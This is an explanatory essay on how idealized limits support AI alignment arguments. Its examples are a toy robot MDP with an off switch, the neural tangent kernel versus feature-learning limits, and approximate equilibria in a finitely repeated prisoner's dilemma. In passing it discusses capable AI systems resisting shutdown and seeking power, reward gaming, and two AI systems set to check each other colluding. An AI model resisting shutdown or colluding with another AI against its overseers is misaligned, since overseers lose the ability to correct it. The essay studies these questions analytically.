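# Idealized limits in AI alignment arguments: optimal policies, universal agents and perfect debaters

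## Policies, optimal agents and trained systems

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some of it consists of experiments on existing systems, and some consists of arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. These arguments often start from an idealized limit, which is a simplified system obtained by letting some quantity, such as computing power or training data, grow to infinity, or by letting error shrink to zero. Examples include an agent that always makes the best possible choice and a pair of debaters who never miss a winning argument. Researchers can prove theorems about ideal agents, which they can rarely do for a large neural network, and then use the theorems to draw conclusions about real systems.

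### A robot with three rooms and an off switch

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018, chapter 3), divides the problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will.

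Suppose an agent is a robot in a building with three rooms in a row, A, B and C. At each time step it is in one of four states (room A, room B, room C or off) and selects an action. It can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring room, and in room A it can also press an off switch. Once off, it stays off. Researchers call a state with no way out terminal, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) observe in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that an agent's shutdown is often modelled as a terminal state. After each step the robot receives a single number as its reward, which is 1 if the step leaves it in room A, 2 if in room C, and 0 if in room B or off.

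The states, actions, rewards and the rule for which state comes next make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix the probabilities of everything that comes next, so the earlier history adds no information. In the robot's building every move always succeeds, but an MDP also allows for chance. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans on a battery with two charge levels. If it searches for cans when the charge is low, it keeps some charge with probability β and runs out with probability 1 − β, in which case it has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3.

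What counts in an MDP is reward over time. The total is the return. Where a process has no natural end, a plain sum of rewards can be infinite, so the usual definition, as in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is a discounted sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%, so a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent with a low γ is short-sighted, giving little weight to later rewards.

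A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. The robot has three possible actions in room A, three in room B and two in room C, so it has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 policies that always do the same thing in the same room. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on a given reward function. For a robot that starts in room A, three courses of action matter:

| From room A, the robot… | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 0.4 | Return, γ = 0.9, if being off paid 3 per step |
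|---|---|---|---|
| stays in A | 10 | 1.67 | 10 |
| goes to C and stays there | 18 | 1.33 | 18 |
| presses the off switch | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The figure of 18 comes from a first step into B that earns no reward, followed by a reward of 2 at every later step: 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 and so on. The trip to C is worth making at γ = 0.9 but not below γ = 0.5, where the optimal policy is to stay put. If the designers had attached a large enough reward to being off, the optimal policy would be to press the switch at once. The building is the same in all three columns. A policy is therefore optimal only for a particular reward function, environment and discount rate, and a claim about what "an optimal agent" does is incomplete until someone specifies all three or proves that the claim holds across many combinations of them.

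The MDP is an idealization even without assuming optimal behaviour. Sutton and Barto describe it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* as "a mathematically idealized form" of the learning problem that permits precise theorems. It assumes that the state contains everything relevant, but most real tasks, as Turner and colleagues point out, are partially observable. A robot, for example, sees only what its cameras capture and has to guess at the rest. The MDP also places the computation of reward outside the agent's control, because the reward defines the task, so it does not neatly describe a system that could rewrite its own reward.

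### Reward function, optimal policy, trained policy

When people talk about what an AI system "is trying to maximize", they tend to merge three things. The reward function is the set of numbers that engineers use in training, here 1 for room A and 2 for room C. The optimal policy follows mathematically from those numbers and exists whether or not anyone computes it. The trained policy is what a finite learning process produces.

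In a small enough MDP, a computer can find the optimal policy exactly. One method, value iteration, keeps a table of estimates of each room's value, starting from 0. Each pass replaces every estimate with the best available sum of the next reward and 0.9 times the estimate for the room that follows. After one pass the table holds 1 for A, 2 for B and 2 for C. After two passes it holds 1.9, 3.8 and 3.8, and staying in A still looks better than leaving, at 1.9 against 1.8. On the third pass, the estimate for C is high enough to make leaving better, at 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 against 2.71 for staying, so the policy switches. Further passes bring the estimates closer to 18, 20 and 20.

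Value iteration works because it is given a model of where each action leads and checks every action on every pass. Most reinforcement learning has neither advantage. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable parameters. The system acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that brought more reward more likely in similar situations. Engineers repeat this many times, and the trained policy is whatever the network computes when they stop.

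Suppose the robot starts in room A and learns this way. Staying gives 1 point immediately. Moving to B gives nothing, and the robot gets the 2 points only if it happens to continue to C. A learner that reacts strongly to its early rewards may settle on staying before it ever sees room C. Its return is then 10 instead of 18, even though going to C is the optimal policy for the same reward function, building and discount rate.

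Theorems guarantee that certain learning methods arrive at an optimal policy, but only under conditions such as trying every action in every state. Turner, who was also lead author on the 2019 paper, objects in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an AI system that tried everything at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself. For the robot, trying every action in room A includes pressing the off switch, which ends only one run in a simulator but ends the learning in a real building unless somebody comes to turn the robot back on.

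More exploration would not close every gap between the reward function and the trained policy. Suppose a lamp stands in room C throughout training. A policy of going to room C and a policy of going to the lamp then choose the same action at every step and earn the same return of 18. Both are optimal in training, so reward cannot favour one over the other. If someone later moves the lamp to room A, the lamp-seeking robot goes there and earns 10. The essay argues more generally that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that reliably accompanies reward.

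Discussing examples such as chess and maze-running, Sutton and Barto write in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." This is unobjectionable as a statement of the designers' aim. As a description of trained systems, it infers what the trained policy does from the reward function, and Turner rejects that inference. He argues that reward is a signal that reshapes the network during training, and that whether the finished system pursues reward is a further question. He later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from sampled rewards without building a model of the environment. His wider prediction, that systems trained by such methods will mostly not come to value reward for its own sake, needs evidence beyond a conceptual essay. The lamp example is enough to establish the distinction between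 the reward function and the trained policy, which does not depend on that prediction.

### Self-play and equilibrium

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself or its earlier versions, and the learning algorithm makes the moves that led to wins more likely. The program needs no human teacher, and its opponent improves as it does.

Against an opponent, "optimal" needs a different definition, because the best policy depends on what the other side does. The usual substitute is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players choose each move a third of the time, every alternative also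 averages zero, so neither has a reason to change. A player who departs from that mixture can be exploited. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. The equilibrium mixture averages zero against anybody. This guarantee makes equilibria attractive in arguments about very capable systems, because it holds however skilled the opponent is.

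Self-play does not automatically lead to equilibrium. If each new version of a rock-paper-scissors program learns the best reply to the version before it, the successor to a rock-player plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the next plays rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, but the series never approaches the equilibrium of playing each move one-third of the time. If each version instead learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions, the program's average play does approach equilibrium in a game this small. As with a single agent, the strategy that training produces can differ from the ideal solution, and the choice of training algorithm affects how much.

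### From ideal agents to real ones

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper on imperfect reward functions, uses "alignment" to mean matching AI systems to their users' intentions. An alignment argument is a case that some class of systems will or won't behave that way, usually made before anyone can check by experiment. Its conclusion may be a warning, such as that capable systems will resist being shut down, or a reassurance, such as that a certain training method will yield honest answers.

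Ideal agents appeal to theorists, who can reason about them without knowing how engineers will build future systems. Turner and colleagues adopt optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. They acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, but they expect their key conclusions to generalize. They also note that reinforcement learning researchers try to bring learned policies closer to optimal.

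The three-room robot shows how much depends on that expectation, because a policy's return does not determine whether it presses the off switch. Under the original rewards, with γ = 0.9, the optimal policy never presses it. Suppose another policy heads for room C in the same way, but presses the switch one time in a hundred whenever it is in room A. Its return from A is 0.99 × 18 = 17.82. This policy is near-optimal, meaning that its return falls short of the optimum by at most a stated amount ε, here 0.18. Yet it shuts itself down in one run out of a hundred, which the optimal policy never does. The badly trained robot that sits in room A for ever earns little more than half the optimum, but like the optimal policy it never presses the switch.

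Several well-known arguments prove something about an ideal agent and conclude something about real ones. This step is sound only if the result transfers, meaning it also holds, at least approximately, for real finite systems. Anyone who relies on the step should give a reason to expect transfer and be able to name an observation that would count against it.

There is a precedent outside alignment, where a correct theorem about infinitely wide neural networks turned out to describe a kind of training that practical networks mostly do not undergo. The best-known case within alignment is Turner and colleagues' theorem that, in many environments, optimal policies tend to seek power for most reward functions. A related family of arguments holds that a system that maximizes an imperfect reward hard enough will defeat the reward's purpose. AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter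 defined, plans perfectly over every computable environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence but also reports "a significant gap" between its theory and current practice. Regret bounds are guarantees on how much reward a learner loses compared with the best policy in hindsight, and they matter most where a single mistake can be permanent. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and the proposal's founding proofs assume that both debaters play perfectly. Some researchers have also tried to measure whether AI models become more like ideal agents as they grow more capable.

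## How infinite-width theory described a regime that real networks leave

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Its width is the number of neurons in a layer. Practical networks are wide, and widening them further often helps, so theorists studied what happens as the width goes to infinity. In 2018 they found an exact answer, which many researchers then used to explain why neural networks train successfully and perform well on new data. The answer is correct, but it applies to a regime (a range of conditions in which a system behaves in the same kind of way) that networks of practical size mostly leave early in training.

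### One network, two scalings

The effect already appears in a network with one input x, a single layer of n neurons and one output. Neuron i multiplies the input by a weight wᵢ and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. The network multiplies the results by a second set of weights vᵢ and adds them up:

f(x) = s × [v₁φ(w₁x) + v₂φ(w₂x) + … + vₙφ(wₙx)]

All the weights start as independent random numbers of typical size 1. The values φ(wᵢx) are the network's features, which the middle layer computes from the input and the last step combines. In an image network, a useful feature might respond to an edge or an ear. The designer chooses the constant s to stop the output from growing with the width. A sum of n random terms with mixed signs has a typical size of √n, so s = 1/√n keeps the typical size of the initial output near 1 at any width.

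Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the current error, the learning rate (which sets the step size), and how strongly the output depends on that weight. Suppose the error and the learning rate are both about 1. With s = 1/√n, the output depends on each wᵢ with a strength of about 1/√n, so one step moves each weight by about 1/√n. Each of these moves changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. The n changes all have the same sign, because every weight moves in the direction that reduces the error, so together they change the output by about 1.

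When s = 1/n, the output depends on each weight with a strength of only 1/n, so a very wide network would barely change at the same learning rate. If the designer raises the learning rate in proportion to n, each weight moves by n × 1/n = 1, and the output again moves by about 1.

| Width n | s = 1/√n: each weight moves by about | s = 1/√n: output moves by about | s = 1/n, learning rate × n: each weight moves by about | s = 1/n, learning rate × n: output moves by about |
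|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a width of a million, a network with 1/√n scaling corrects its output through a million tiny adjustments. Its features stay almost as random as they were at the start, and in the infinite-width limit they don't change at all. With 1/n scaling, the features keep changing at every width. Both limits are mathematically sound, but the network learns features only in the second. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) reports that, for two-layer networks, an earlier classification of all the infinite-width limits implies that the others are in some sense degenerate.

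### The neural tangent kernel

When weights barely move, a straight-line approximation around their starting values describes the network well, just as a tangent describes a short stretch of a curve. The network is then linear in its weights, and a single function K determines how it learns. To get K(x, x′) for two inputs, take each weight, multiply the strength with which it affects the output at x by the strength with which it affects the output at x′, and add up the products. A training step on x′ changes the output at x by

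−(learning rate) × K(x, x′) × (error at x′).

K(x, x′) measures how much a correction on one example, x′, changes the output on another, x. If K is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the output at x′ is too high by 2, a gradient step on x′ lowers the output at x by 0.1. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the function in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that with 1/√n scaling in every layer, K approaches a fixed function as the widths grow and stays constant during training. This function depends only on the number of layers, φ and the spread of the initial weights, so it is determined before training begins. Learning from a fixed measure of similarity between examples is called the kernel method, an older technique that statisticians understand well. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*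 (2019) proved that a sufficiently wide, fully trained network of a common type makes the same predictions as kernel regression.

These results explained a fact that had puzzled theorists: training a neural network usually succeeds, even though its error as a function of its weights has many places where gradient descent could get stuck. With a fixed K, training amounts to minimizing a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the network's outputs, and under mild conditions gradient descent reaches the minimum.

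Jacot and colleagues also tested the theory on finite networks. On points around a circle, the kernel of a network of width 500 had visibly grown after 200 training steps, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. When they trained networks on four data points, the results came close to the theoretical distribution even at width 50. Having so few data points relative to the number of neurons turned out to matter. They also remarked that the 1/√n factors "reduce greatly the influence of the connection weights during training" in wide networks.

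### Lazy training without infinite width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this behaviour lazy training and showed that it does not depend on width. Training is lazy when the error falls substantially while the model stays close to its linear approximation. Almost any model whose initial output is near zero will train lazily if its output is multiplied by a large constant, because tiny weight changes are then enough to produce the required outputs. The 1/√n scaling contains such a constant. Compared with 1/n, it multiplies the output by √n, which is 10 at a width of 100 and 1,000 at a width of a million.

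Their experiments used a "teacher" network with three neurons to generate training data for a larger "student" network. With 100-dimensional inputs, the student's error on new data increased with width under 1/√n scaling and stayed close to zero under 1/n. A later repetition of one of their demonstrations kept the student at 200 neurons and changed only the multiplier on its output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved, although the error still fell.

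Chizat and colleagues then turned to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Widened versions of two image networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet, classified 89.7% and 91.0% of new photographs correctly after normal training. In the lazy regime they classified only 61.7% and 56.7% correctly, well below the 82% to 84% that others had reached with features fixed in advance. Part of that gap comes from slow optimization. The lazy networks got only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own training photographs right, so they had not finished fitting the data, and a linearized network with a specially designed architecture had reached 77.4% in other work. Chizat and colleagues therefore claimed that the wide networks "which exhibit good performances are far from this asymptotic behavior", but did not deny that wide networks become lazy.

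### Limits in which features change

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that infinitely wide networks of any depth can learn features. They considered a family of scalings, each of which sets how the learning rate and each layer's weights and initial weight sizes depend on the width. Some scalings make the outputs blow up, and some keep training from changing the network's function. They proved that every remaining scaling leads either to a limit that learns features or to a kernel limit, never to both. The proof covers plain layered networks with certain smooth versions of φ, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width.

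Yang and Hu also showed that the default settings in PyTorch, a widely used software library, lead to a kernel limit when the learning rate falls fast enough with width to keep training stable. Finite networks with those settings do learn features, but they learn less and less as the width goes to infinity. Yang and Hu proposed a modified scaling, the maximal update parametrization, that lets every layer change as much as possible while training remains stable.

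Pretraining shows most clearly what the kernel limit loses. Engineers pretrain a network on a large general dataset and reuse its features for other tasks, but in the kernel limit the pretrained features are the same as random ones, so pretraining doesn't help. Yang and Hu computed the kernel limit and a feature-learning limit for Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word from running text. The numbers for American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit but separated into groups in the feature-learning limit. On a word-analogy test and on a task of recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples, the feature-learning limit beat both the kernel limit and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they grew wider.

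### Finite networks against the kernel

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020), the most systematic early comparison, had mixed results. It compared three kinds of network, each trained on CIFAR-10, with their infinite-width kernels. One was fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 neurons. The other two were convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, and had eight layers of 512 channels. The researchers began with a small learning rate, where the theory should apply best, and then added common training practices one at a time. Computing a single kernel for the most demanding design took about 1,200 GPU hours.

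The infinite-width kernels beat the finite networks for the fully connected design and for one of the two convolutional designs. The finite network won for the other convolutional design, which pools its features by averaging them over the whole image before the final layer. Much of the kernels' advantage over fully connected networks came from random variation between training runs. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained finite networks closed that gap, and it put the pooled convolutional networks well ahead of the best kernels. Lee and colleagues also found that large learning rates and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, break the match between finite networks and kernels even at large widths. Both are common in practice and generally improved accuracy.

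Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly error falls as training data increases. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic photographs, using the 1/√n scaling so that the network and the kernel would agree at infinite width. For the network and both kernels they tested, the error fell roughly as a power of the number of training images. The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the kernel of the same finite network at its random starting point. Ten times as much data therefore halves the network's error but cuts the infinite-width kernel's by only 39%. The kernel's error relative to the network's keeps growing with more data, which is stronger evidence against the kernel theory than a gap of a few points of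 accuracy at one dataset size.

The network in this experiment had 64 channels. With 16 or 1,024 channels the exponents were 0.276 and 0.279, still well above the kernel's. Vyas and colleagues then held the data at 4,000 images and kept widening the network. Its performance improved, peaked and then declined towards that of the infinite kernel. The network was approaching its limit, as the theorem predicts, and getting worse as it did so. The decline was clearer in a second task, telling odd from even house numbers, where they could use 1,000 images and widths up to 4,096.

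The kernel equivalence needs a width much larger than the number of training examples, as in the early test with 50 neurons and four data points. Almost all practical networks are trained on far more examples than their width. When Vyas and colleagues trained a network on 64,000 images, it behaved very similarly to its initial kernel for about 140 batches, roughly half a pass through the data, and then left the kernel regime. The network's own kernel then improved steadily for most of the training. They did not claim that this happens for every dataset and architecture.

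A model with frozen features cannot concentrate on the few aspects of the data that matter. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) reviews theoretical work showing that, on standard spherical data, the neural tangent kernel is no better than a polynomial kernel and cannot adapt to low-dimensional structure. If an answer depends on three directions out of a hundred, a network whose weights move can learn to focus on those three, while the kernel's weighting of directions is fixed before training. The kernel is still somewhat informative about real networks. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found that the match between a task and the kernel at initialization gives a good ranking of how hard different tasks are for deep networks to learn.

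### Where the question stands in 2025 and 2026

It is now largely settled that infinitely wide networks can learn features. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey co-written by Jacot, report that this is widely accepted and judge that the kernel limit is "not the right one to study". The feature-learning scaling has also become useful to engineers, because it lets them tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and carry them over to a large one (*Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, 2025). *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) treats the regime as determined jointly by initial scale, learning rate and width, much as the two-scaling example does.

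The replacement limit, which allows feature learning, is also inaccurate for some real networks. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that when width goes to infinity while the data stays fixed, this limit describes wide convolutional networks well on simple tasks like CIFAR-10, but overestimates performance when the dataset is large relative to the model, as it is when developers train large language models. Theorists have responded by letting several quantities grow at once. The *Lecture notes* (2026) on feature learning, for instance, send the number of training examples and the width to infinity at the same rate. Simon and colleagues stress that taking width to infinity first and data second may give a different answer from taking them together, and that the result can depend on the ratio between them.

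A similar choice arises for depth, the number of layers. Scaling each layer's contribution by 1/depth gives one stable infinite-depth limit, and scaling it by 1/√depth gives another. In realistic language-model architectures, the two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) points out that practitioners still apply weight decay by default in the feature-learning regime, although the kernel-based arguments for it no longer hold there, and that this regime has no theoretical toolkit comparable to the kernel regime's. The kernel description may still be roughly right for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning takes place in a nearly linear regime.

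Many theorists still believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to some infinite model. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has stated it precisely or proved it. They say that a general benefit of finite size that cannot be obtained any other way would refute it. Vyas and colleagues found a peak at intermediate width, but this does not refute the hypothesis, because Yang and Hu had already obtained the benefit at infinite width by changing the scaling.

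### What failed, and what to keep

Nobody found an error in the kernel theorems, but people wrongly inferred that practical networks, being very wide, behave like the infinite-width limit in those theorems. Which limit a network approaches depends on what happens to the output scale, learning rate, amount of data and training time as the width grows. The scaling that made the mathematics tractable also removed feature learning, which was a large part of what people wanted to explain. The theory's internal consistency and its agreement with small tests could not reveal this problem. Revealing it took experiments on finite networks at realistic ratios of data to width, and measurements of the quantity in dispute.

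The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's main lesson from the episode was to be wary of intuitions that depend on a network "building up structure slowly", and to check that an alignment method at least works in the local linear regime. In that regime, everything is in some sense there at the start, and training only perturbs the weights slightly. A safety method that relies on inspecting a network during training and catching a dangerous capability while it is half-formed would fail this check. Training in that regime only changes how the network combines features that existed from the beginning, so there is no half-formed stage to catch.

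Christiano did not think real training stays in the kernel regime. He noted that the number of data points is usually large relative to the width, and that taking many gradient steps is valuable even after careful initialization, so alignment researchers still have to deal with long training paths. He thought a proposal that worked only in the kernel regime would probably not apply directly to real networks, though it might offer a hint. He used the limit only as a test case. If fine-tuning is close to linear, the test also covers a stage of training that developers use on almost every deployed language model.

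## When a result about a limit holds for finite systems

Theorists who applied the kernel theorems to networks of practical size assumed the results would transfer. A theorem about the limit cannot guarantee this by itself, because a limit can have a property that none of the systems approaching it has. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, ... are all below 1, but their limit is 1.

To apply a result about a limit to finite systems, a theorist has to prove convergence, meaning that systems get arbitrarily close to the limit's behaviour as they grow. An engineer with a particular system also needs a rate of convergence, which gives how large the system must be for a given accuracy. Theorists proved convergence for the kernel limit, but most practical networks are too narrow for the limit to describe them accurately.

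### Four questions about any limit

Four questions help to settle whether a result transfers:

1. What goes to its limit, what stays fixed, and does the order matter? In the kernel limit, width goes to infinity while the number of training examples stays fixed. Developers of real networks increase both.
2. Do systems near the limit nearly have the property? The robot that heads for room C but sometimes presses its off switch earns 99% of the optimal return, yet it lacks the optimal policy's property of never shutting itself down.
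3. Are real systems near enough? Somebody has to measure the distance. A network that follows its kernel for half a pass through the data is near enough for that half-pass and no longer.
4. Does training move towards this limit or towards another? Two ways of scaling the same network lead to different infinite-width limits, and a rock-paper-scissors program that always learns the best reply to its predecessor goes round in circles instead of approaching equilibrium.

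Game theory offers a case small enough to work through with ordinary arithmetic, and in it the order of the limits decides the answer.

### Cooperation in a long but finite game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose they play N rounds, both know N, and each wants the highest average payoff per round.

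Exactly rational players always defect. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect in that round. Since both know this, cooperating in the round before can't secure later cooperation, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player averages 1 per round, when mutual cooperation would have given 3. Making the game longer doesn't help, because the argument holds for any finite number of rounds.

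Now suppose the players ignore very small gains. A set of strategies is an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, if no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy alone. With ε = 0 this is an ordinary equilibrium. Let both players follow a trigger strategy, cooperating until somebody defects and defecting from then on. If neither deviates, each earns 3N in total. A player who defects with k rounds still to come gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, so it earns 5 + k from that point on instead of 3 + 3k. The gain is 2 − 2k, which is 2 in the last round, 0 in the round before it and negative any earlier. A player can therefore gain at most 2 over the whole game by deviating, or 2/N per round. In a game of 100 rounds, this raises the player's total from 300 to 302 and the average from 3.00 to 3.02. Players who ignore gains below ε per round can cooperate throughout the game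 once 2/N is below ε.

| Rounds N | Gain per round from the best deviation | Can full cooperation survive if ε = 0.05? | If ε = 0.005? | If ε = 0.0005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | no | no | no |
| 100 | 0.02 | yes | no | no |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | yes | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | yes | yes | yes |

In every row, the answer becomes "no" once ε is small enough. Once ε is below 1/N, players who do not randomize cannot cooperate at all, because anyone who cooperates in the last round with any cooperation could gain at least 1 by defecting there. In every column, the answer becomes "yes" once the game is long enough. So if ε goes to zero first and then N goes to infinity, the players defect in every round and average 1, but if N goes to infinity first, they can cooperate in every round and average 3.

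Both calculations are correct. "Perfectly rational players in an endlessly long game" does not describe a single case until someone specifies how ε and N change together. Full cooperation can survive while ε × N is above 2, and that product stays the same if players become ten times more exact while the game becomes ten times longer. The approximation only adds possibilities, since always defecting is an equilibrium at every value of ε.

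The economist Roy Radner introduced this line of analysis in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, and cooperation there means that the firms limit competition with one another at their customers' expense. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, explain that Radner maintained cooperation as ε fell by continually lengthening the game. This corresponds to moving down and to the right in the table while staying among the "yes" entries. If the length is fixed while ε falls, cooperation disappears, as the exact theory predicts.

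In this example, the more rounds there are, the closer players must be to perfect rationality for the exact theorem to describe them. Suppose players ignore gains below 0.05 per round. Over 10 rounds, their tolerance is below 1/N, which is 0.1, and the theorem describes them correctly. Over 100 rounds, 1/N is only 0.01, and the same players may cooperate from start to finish.

How two learning programs behaved would depend on their training. If they start from full cooperation, one may learn that it gains by defecting in the last round. The other then gains by defecting in the last two rounds, and so on back through the game. The first step gains a program only 2 points and each later step only 3, out of a total of about 300, so noisy learning may miss these gains. If developers stop training after ten steps, the programs will still cooperate for 90 of the 100 rounds.

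### Small from the start, large at the time

Whether a gain is below ε also depends on when it is measured. Mailath and colleagues study a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, in which defecting in the last round gains 1 and players discount later payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 1 that lies 500 rounds ahead is worth about 0.007 at the start of the game, so at that point the trigger strategies are within 0.007 of the best possible payoff. In the last round, though, the gain is a full 1. Mailath and colleagues therefore propose measuring the gain from each deviation when it happens, and they show that under this measure the players defect in every round for any ε below 1.

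Radner also considered a measure in between, in which a player averages payoffs over the rounds that remain. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain from defecting in the last round is then 2 divided by the number of rounds left. Players with ε = 0.05 can cooperate until about 40 rounds remain, then must start defecting. With the same ε, cooperation can thus last to the end, stop some way before it or never begin, depending on the measure.

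The same ambiguity affects near-optimal policies. A policy whose return from the starting state is within ε of the optimum may still make very large mistakes in situations that are rare or far in the future, because those situations contribute little to that return. To judge a system described as "almost optimal", we need to know where it falls short.

Mailath and colleagues prove that if distant events have little effect on payoffs, any converging sequence of approximate equilibria in one fixed game converges to an exact equilibrium as ε shrinks to zero. This result doesn't apply to Radner's sequence, because the game changes from one term to the next.

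They also relate approximate equilibrium to errors in the analyst's model. If the true payoffs differ from the modelled ones by at most ε/2, an exact equilibrium of the true game is an ε-equilibrium of the modelled one. Conversely, every ε-equilibrium in strategies without randomization is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs are within ε/2 of the modelled ones. In the 100-round game, an error of 0.01 in the average payoffs is enough to make full cooperation exactly rational. Even someone who believes that the players are perfect optimizers can't rule out full cooperation without knowing their payoffs to that accuracy.

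### Prediction, stress tests and bounds

People use ideal agents for at least three purposes, and the evidence that would justify one may be useless for another.

The most demanding is prediction, as in the argument that capable AI systems will resist shutdown because optimal policies do. All four questions apply. The evidence has to include measurements of trained systems that show how far they are from the ideal and whether the predicted behaviour becomes more common as they get closer to it. For the repeated game, we would need to know how small a gain the players notice and how long they expect to play, because a theorem about ε = 0 doesn't supply either number.

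An ideal agent can also be used to test a safety proposal, much as cryptographers ask whether a cipher would survive an attacker with unlimited computing power. The one-time pad would, because it combines the message with a secret random key that is as long as the message and never reused. An unlimited attacker could break the RSA cipher by factoring the large number on which it depends, but people still use RSA because nobody knows how to factor such numbers in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence of security, while how much a failure matters depends on how close real attackers come to the ideal one. Christiano's check that an alignment method at least works in the kernel regime is similar, since it doesn't require real networks to stay in that regime.

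A stress test against an ideal agent is only worth running if that agent is the worst case, which depends on what one fears. For a player who fears being cheated, the worst opponent is one who always defects. But customers of two competing firms are harmed when the firms cooperate, so a regulator who relied on the exact theorem to rule out collusion would be assuming the best case. The same danger arises if a safety scheme sets two AI systems to check each other and its designers trust that perfectly rational systems would never collude, because a slight imperfection may be enough to make collusion possible.

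The third purpose is to bound what any system could do. In the repeated game, the two payoffs in a round never add up to more than 6, so no pair of players can average more than 3 each, however well they play. Using this bound doesn't require showing that real players are near any limit. The ideal agent only has to be at least as good as every real one. Evidence about real systems still affects how informative the bound is, since a bound far above anything achievable gives little guidance. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI mainly in this way, as the upper end of a scale on which real systems rank lower.

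### The defence of unbounded analysis

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, have also defended idealized work as a way to test whether anyone understands a problem. In their method, unbounded analysis, they ask how one would solve the problem with unlimited computing power. If nobody can answer, the obstacle is a lack of understanding, which faster machines will not fix.

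Chess is the standard illustration. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton", must conceal a person, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and no move in chess does. The Turk did conceal a person, but Poe was wrong that a machine could not play chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly, by following every possible line of play to its end and working backwards. He estimated that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. He then described usable shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and roughly scoring the resulting positions. A faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he did not know what it should compute. Shannon's perfect program was too slow to use, but it made clear what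 the shortcuts were approximating.

The argument also applies to alignment. In MIRI's view, if researchers cannot specify, even with unlimited computation, an agent that lets its operators correct it and neither resists nor manipulates them, then they do not yet know what they are asking for. Training a large network and hoping it behaves this way is, on this view, a poor substitute for knowing.

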